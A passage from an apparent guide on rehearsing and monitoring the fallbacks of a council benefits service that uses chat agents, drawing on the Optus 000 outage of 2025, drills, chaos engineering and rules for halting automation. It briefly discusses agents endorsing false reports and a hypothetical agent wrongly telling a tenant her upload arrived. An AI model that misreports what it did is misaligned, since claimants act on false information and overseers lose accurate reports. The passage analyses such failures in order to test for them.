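If 88 in 120 of the 2,000 hourly contacts in the earlier call-centre example needed a person to finish them, the desk would receive about 1,467 cases an hour and could handle 240. Healthcare tasks are too different from benefit enquiries for this to be a forecast. But agents that all follow the same sensible plan during the same fault could easily overload the desk. The thresholds in *Act or Escalate?* have the same weakness when each agent decides without knowing how long the queue is.

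### What the tests leave out about the person

None of these studies continues until a person's harm deadline. HoosierHelp stops after eight turns of conversation, and Iannillo's runs stop after 50 minutes. Those limits keep the tests manageable, but the tenant's money has to leave by day nine, and an agent that recovers from a fault on day ten would still pass most of these tests.

The simulated people are also unusually persistent. Li and colleagues' impatient person complains about the questions and then answers them, but a real person might close the chat. This could be one reason impatience had so little effect on the results. The council can give its simulated tenant a rule for leaving, such as giving up after two failed uploads or ten minutes, and vary the rule. It also needs simulated tenants who use other languages or a screen reader, or who get help from a relative. Li and colleagues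 acknowledge that their simulation does not capture differences in language or in people's trust in the service.

Correcting a false statement later may not help either. In the airline tests, 26 of the 27 agents that found the evidence too late had stopped endorsing the false report by the end. He et al. point out that this does not establish that anyone repaired the earlier effects. If the tenant reads "Your payslip has arrived" and closes the chat, an agent that discovers the truth five minutes later can no longer tell her there. A test should record what the tenant believes when she leaves, and whether any later correction reaches her by text, email or post in time for her to act.

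The council can combine these additions by repeating its earlier test of the false "received" message. This time the simulated tenant leaves as soon as the agent confirms the upload, and the test clock moves forward to Friday before testers apply the pass rule. If the agent notices the missing file and requests a handover, the test must also include an officer who may be busy, decline the case or never see the request. Testers can simulate these outcomes, but they will have to guess how often each occurs until they try the handover with real staff.

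## Rehearse with staff and watch the live service

In a simulation, a script determines whether an officer accepts the tenant's case. A real officer may be in a meeting, or may have lost her permission to lift suspensions when she changed teams. She may never have seen the paper form, and the call-centre contractor's duty manager may have no number for anyone at the council. The council has to rehearse with the staff who would do the work, to find out whether they answer, have the authority to act, can manage without their usual software and can get what they need from other organisations.

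### The Optus outage of September 2025

If a phone's own network in Australia cannot carry an emergency call to 000, the phone should fall back to another company's network, which engineers call "camping on". Chisholm's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* says the law requires this. But when a firewall upgrade at Optus blocked emergency calls on 18 September 2025, only 150 of 605 affected callers got through, 66 on another company's network and 84 by a different path within Optus.

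Optus's board commissioned an independent review from Kerry Schott. Most of the times below come from reports on her findings in the trade newsletter CommsDay, which TelSoc reprints. Chisholm, a senior official at the communications department, said when the department heard from Optus. The New Daily (2025) reported the evening's events from a timeline shown to a Senate hearing.

| Time | Event |
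|---|---|
| Shortly after midnight | Nokia, Optus's contractor, locks a gateway without diverting emergency calls |
| Over the next half-hour or so | Two alerts go off. Nokia puts the first down to the planned work. Optus asks whether the second is related, and nobody investigates. |
| After the work | Routine checks show call failures rising, and nobody notices |
| 10:13 a.m. to 2:11 p.m. | Five customers tell the call centre that they cannot reach 000 |
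| 1:31 p.m. | South Australia's ambulance service alerts Optus, which then makes test calls |
| 1:51 p.m. | Optus declares a major incident |
| 2:20 p.m. | Optus tells Nokia to unlock the gateway, and service returns within minutes |
| 2:52 p.m. | Optus tells the department that the problem is over and affected up to 10 calls |
| About 9 p.m. | Frontline staff learn of two deaths. Executives do not read the emails until morning. |
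| About 3:30 p.m. the next day | The department learns the full scale |

Chisholm linked the outage to three deaths. Optus later put the number at two, and coroners were still investigating in September 2026, according to The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*.

The fallback failed partly because it depended on how each phone behaved and how long its owner would wait. In laboratory tests after the outage, some phones took 40 to 60 seconds to reach another network, and the caller heard only silence, according to iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on*. EFTM (2025) points out that most people would hang up and redial, which restarts the search. A laboratory test could therefore have passed because the engineer waited a full minute.

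Telstra, which answers 000 calls for the whole country, did not notice the outage either. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* quotes Telstra as saying that 66 extra calls over 14 hours were too few to stand out. The missing calls were also hard to see because the service answered 11.7 million calls in 2025, or about 18,700 in an average 14 hours, and losing 455 would lower that 14-hour total by only 2.4%. Optus had the same difficulty because it monitored emergency calls as one national figure, which hid a failure in a few states.

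A test call just after midnight would probably have exposed the fault. Communications Alliance (2023), an industry body, had already published a script for technicians testing 000 after an upgrade. About a quarter of callers got through, so one test call might not have been enough. If each test call had the same 25% chance of connecting, three would all connect only 1.6% of the time (0.25³). The calls should come from different phone models in the affected area, because phones of the same model may all succeed or all fail.

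Schott blamed a lack of care and discipline. Surfing Complexity disagrees, noting that the engineer correctly followed a procedure that three reviewers had approved, and that a colleague had chosen to isolate the firewall as a precaution. The second explanation is more useful for planning a rehearsal, because even careful people can approve a procedure with a missing step. A test call exposes the omission whatever its cause.

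Optus has since introduced daily test calls in every state and territory, checks before and after network changes, state-by-state monitoring, and mandatory escalation of customers' reports, according to *Optus update* (Davis, 2025). New industry rules announced by the communications regulator, ACMA (2025), also require companies to test changes that could affect emergency calls. In July 2026 the regulator took Optus Mobile to court, alleging that it had breached two legal obligations on 1,005 occasions (ACMA, 2026). The court has not yet ruled.

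### Start at a table, then use test cases

The cheapest rehearsal is a tabletop walk-through. The council brings together everyone with a part in the fallback, including suppliers, and a facilitator announces one problem at a time. Each person should explain what they would do next and, where they can, show it, such as by dialling the contractor's emergency number or logging in to the spare account. An afternoon of this usually reveals out-of-date telephone numbers and tasks that two teams each thought the other would do.

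Australia held a large exercise of this kind a month after the outage, with more than 130 people from telephone companies, emergency services and governments. The Department of Infrastructure says the exercise was discussion-based and led to agreed work on outage notifications. That was a sensible priority because Optus had sent its notice to the wrong email address, as SBS's *Optus sent triple-zero outage notification to the wrong email address, department says* reports. A five-minute test, in which someone sends a notice and waits for the recipient to reply, can find a wrong address that people might miss in hours of discussion.

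New Zealand's electricity regulator, the Electricity Authority, ran an exercise in 2026 in which participants had to respond to messages in a communications simulator. They gave feedback in a "hot debrief" straight afterwards and in a later survey, according to the regulator's *Industry Exercise 2026 report*. The immediate debrief is worth copying because people quickly forget what they didn't know at the time.

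The next stage is a drill, in which staff handle invented cases with working equipment. The drill tests whether they can do what they said they could in the tabletop exercise. For example, an officer who said she could pay someone without the case system is asked to send £1 to a test account.

### A drill for payment day

Suppose the identity service and the telephone line both fail at 8 a.m. on Thursday, day nine, four hours before the payment run closes. The chat agent still works but cannot get anyone past the identity check. The remaining routes are the counter, email, the printed list of people with deadlines, and the default payment.

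The council cannot switch off a national identity service, and real claimants need the telephone, so it blocks both only for the invented claimants and the officers taking part. Other staff handle ordinary cases. A test payment batch closes at noon alongside the real one and sends money only to test accounts. Staff know there will be a drill this month but not which day. The six invented claimants test different ways the fallback can fail.

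| Claimant | What the case tests | Result the council wants |
|---|---|---|
| Officer approved her claim on Wednesday | Whether the approval reaches the payment run | Full payment in the noon batch |
| No decision yet, default payment scheduled | Whether money leaves without anyone acting | Default payment in the noon batch |
| Default payment already used, arrives at the counter at 9:30 with passport and payslip | Identification, decision and payment without the usual software | Money in her account on Thursday |
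| Deaf, has used her default payment, emails her payslip at 9 a.m. | Whether anyone with authority reads the mailbox | Money in her account on Thursday |
| Default payment already used, makes no contact | Whether staff work through the printed list | An officer reaches her before noon and arranges payment |
| Impostor who wants the money sent to a new bank account | Whether staff keep to the strict check when they are busy | Refusal and an appointment |

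A controller runs the drill and can stop it at any time. Observers write down what happens without helping.

1. At 8 a.m. the controller starts the faults without an announcement. The observers record who notices first and whom they tell.
2. At 10 a.m. the controller sends away the officer who usually makes manual payments. Someone else has to find the instructions and has to have permission to pay.
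3. At 11 a.m. the controller reports that the identity service is back, although it still rejects half of the logins. Staff have to decide whether to stop using paper.
4. At noon the batch closes, and the debrief starts 15 minutes later.
5. On Friday the controller checks the test accounts and applies the pass rule to each case.

The council can work out beforehand whether the plan has enough staff. Suppose 45 real claimants have rent due before the next payment run and no default payment left. At 20 minutes a case on paper, four officers who start at 9 a.m. finish 36 by noon. The other nine need manual payments. If the bank accepts only five of those a day, four people miss their rent even if every officer does the job perfectly. Five officers would only just finish all 45 by noon, so six would be safer.

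In the debrief, it is useful to ask why a mistaken choice made sense at the time. For example, an officer may have sent the deaf claimant a message asking her to call because the only template on the screen contained a telephone number. The council should fix the template and repeat the drill with a different shift, because one team's success in one drill is weak evidence of how the rest of the staff would do. Managers should not use the results to discipline anyone, because people who fear a drill will hide their mistakes. Schott thought that poor morale at Nokia's offshore operation might similarly discourage staff from challenging errors.

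### A limited fault in the live service

Test cases cannot reproduce everything real claimants do, so the last stage is to cause a small fault in the live service. This practice, known as chaos engineering, grew out of work at internet companies. In the early 2000s Jesse Robbins, an Amazon manager who had trained as a firefighter, ran "GameDay" exercises in which he deliberately caused major failures. Around 2010 Netflix built Chaos Monkey, a program that switched off randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers were there to respond.

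The method later became more like a scientific experiment. Engineers choose a measure of normal service, predict that it will stay steady during a certain fault, inject the fault for a small share of users and look for evidence against the prediction. If they already expect the fault to do serious harm, they repair the weakness first. By that rule, the council should never inject the payment-day pair into the live service, because the map already shows that it is likely to strand people.

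A more suitable live exercise would make the document store unavailable to 1% of people for one hour, and send them to the human desk. In the earlier call-centre example, with 2,000 contacts an hour, that is 20 people. The desk can take 40 more cases an hour than usual, so it has room for all of them. The council would also set these limits:

- Nobody takes part if their rent is due within two weeks, if they have told the council about a disability, illness or risk of eviction, or if they have opted out.
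- An officer with authority to accept documents is waiting before the fault starts.
- The fault ends by itself after an hour, even if the testing software crashes.
- The controller ends it early if anyone waits more than ten minutes, if anyone leaves without a result, or if a real fault appears elsewhere.
- Staff contact every affected person by the next working day, explain what happened, and cover any loss.

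If 20 people go through the exercise and none are stranded, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. The exercise is better for finding unexpected problems than for estimating that rate. For example, it may reveal that a desk officer's screen rejects photographs of payslips.

### People who have not agreed

The main argument for live exercises is that people already face real faults without having agreed to, often at night or on payment day, with no officer waiting to help. An exercise that inconveniences 20 people for an hour on a quiet Tuesday could prevent much worse disruption for thousands. This argument is sound up to a point, but it could justify almost any experiment if the predicted benefit were large enough.

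Benefit claimants also have less choice than Netflix customers. They cannot move to another council for their housing benefit, and many would worry that opting out might count against them. The person who loses an hour may never gain anything from the repair, so the council should never risk one person's rent to help others. Deliberately causing a fault in the live service is acceptable only if the worst likely result is a short delay that staff can fully put right.

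Asking for volunteers would be fairer, but volunteers are probably more confident and better at dealing with officials than other claimants, so the results would look too good. Warning people just before the fault would change what they do. A reasonable compromise is a general notice with an easy opt-out, the limits above, and approval by someone outside the team, ideally with claimants' representatives involved. Because this is weaker than real consent, the exclusions have to be strict. The exclusions also keep the people with most to lose out of every live exercise, so the council has to cover them with invented cases and with paid volunteers who have the same access needs.

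Tests can harm people outside the experiment too. Schott's review encouraged customers to test whether their phones could reach 000, though the law requires companies to minimise calls that are not genuine, as Surfing Complexity notes. Australia has more than 30 million mobile phones, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Triple Zero Custodian* (2026). One test call a year from each would add about 82,000 calls a day to the 32,000 that operators now answer. The review therefore called for a separate system for testing phones. The council's test calls need a limit for the same reason.

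### Five live measures

Rehearsals are occasional, so the council also needs measures that show when people are getting stuck today.

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Cases started against cases finished | Follow everyone who started in the same week until completion or remedy | Closures for no reply look like finished cases |
| Age of the oldest open case | Days since the person first tried to make contact | A reopened case may get a new start date |
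| Time to a person with authority | From the first attempt until someone who can decide accepts the case | People who never get through disappear from the average |
| Repeat contacts | People who return within seven days, by any channel | The figure falls when people give up |
| People who disappeared | A weekly sample of those who stopped responding | Staff may reach only the easiest ones |

The first measure has to follow the same people from start to finish. If 1,000 cases start in a week and 1,000 finish, the totals match, but 60 of the finished cases may have started in earlier weeks, which would leave 60 of the new claimants still waiting.

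Averages hide the cases that matter most. If 99 open cases are one day old and one is 60 days old, the average age is only 1.6 days. People who never reach an officer also have to count as still waiting.

Each measure also needs a breakdown by area, channel and kind of person, for the reason that Optus's national figure failed.

Following up with people who stopped responding takes the most work. Suppose 400 claimants did so this week. Staff choose 50 at random and reach 40, of whom six still need help. If none of the ten they could not reach needs help, 12% of the sample does, and if all ten do, the figure is 32%. That suggests that between 48 and 128 of the 400 still need help, before allowing for sampling error.

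Australian telephone companies have a legal duty to do something similar after a major outage. They try to contact everyone whose emergency call failed, and must refer anyone they cannot reach to the emergency services, including the police, who may visit. The Senate committee that investigated the outages called the procedures "fragmented" and wanted a review, according to Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra’s hands* (2026). The basic design is still right, because when a company cannot reach someone, it passes the case to someone else to try again instead of closing it.

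### Why a containment rate can reward stranding

Suppliers of chat agents often report a containment rate, the share of contacts that never reach staff. A high rate saves money and can be good for claimants if the agent solved their problems, but the rate does not measure whether it did.

Suppose 1,000 people contact the council's agent in a week, and the supplier then moves the button for requesting a person to a less obvious page.

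| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People whose problem the agent solves | 820 | 820 |
| People who reach staff | 100 | 60 |
| People whose problem staff solve | 90 | 54 |
| People who leave with neither a solution nor a member of staff | 80 | 120 |
| Containment rate | 90% | 94% |
| People who get a result | 910 | 874 |

The containment rate rises by four points, although the agent solves no more problems than before. The council saves about four staff hours, at six minutes a case, but 36 more people go without a result.

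Repeat contacts distort the containment rate further. If the tenant tries the agent on four days and reaches an officer on the fifth, the supplier can report four of her five contacts as contained. The rate would also reach 100% if the telephone line and every other route to staff failed.

The council could instead base the supplier's pay on the share of people whose cases are completed by their harm deadline, with or without staff help, and who do not have to come back about the same problem. It can still track how much work reaches the desk to plan staffing, but a supplier should never earn more when a claimant gives up.

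### What should halt the automation

Halting everything would also stop the payment run, so the council needs to decide in advance what stops and what continues. In a halt, the software makes no new suspensions, refusals, automatic closures or debt recoveries. Payments continue, and claimants can still send documents and get help.

| Sign of trouble | First action | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
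| A daily test case fails twice in a row | Halt the affected harmful actions | The software, automatically |
| A claimant, landlord or other organisation reports that nobody can get through | Test that exact route within 15 minutes, and halt if it fails | Any officer on duty |
| The desk cannot clear its urgent cases before their deadlines | Halt, extend deadlines and call in reserves | Duty manager |
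| Three or more of 20 randomly checked suspensions are wrong | Halt suspensions and review recent ones | Duty manager |
| The payment file leaves out people who should be in it | Correct the file or pay them manually before the deadline | Payments officer |

The rule for reviewing suspensions depends on how many mistakes the council will tolerate. If 5% of suspensions are wrong, a weekly sample of 20 will contain three or more errors about 7.5% of the time, causing an unnecessary halt roughly every 13 weeks. If 30% are wrong, the sample will trigger a halt about 96% of the time. A larger sample would make both unnecessary and missed halts less common but would take more staff time.

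A single outside report is worth testing because it may be the first sign of a wider fault. In September 2025 one call to 000 from a Samsung phone on another network failed. Investigations then found that certain older Samsung phones might not reach 000 if the Telstra and Optus networks were both down and only Vodafone's was available, a fault that ordinary calls would never have revealed. Software updates could not fix about 49,000 of these phones.

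Any officer should be able to stop the software, but only a named senior manager should restart it, and only after a complete test case has passed and staff have a plan for everyone the fault affected. Unnecessary stops by junior staff, the usual objection to this rule, are less harmful than missing a real fault. A false alarm that delays 20 justified suspensions of £150 a week by one day costs about £430, some of which the council can recover, while several people could lose their homes if nobody stops the software during a real fault.

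The council must also have the right and the technical means to halt a supplier's component without waiting for the supplier to agree. The instructions should fit on one page and include a telephone number that someone answers at night. One of Optus's crisis manuals had more than 40 pages, and Schott doubted that anyone would read it in a crisis. She also thought the central crisis team should have taken over from the network unit on the evening of the outage. The council can avoid arguments about who should take charge by naming a lead for every shift and a deputy who takes over if the lead has not replied within ten minutes.
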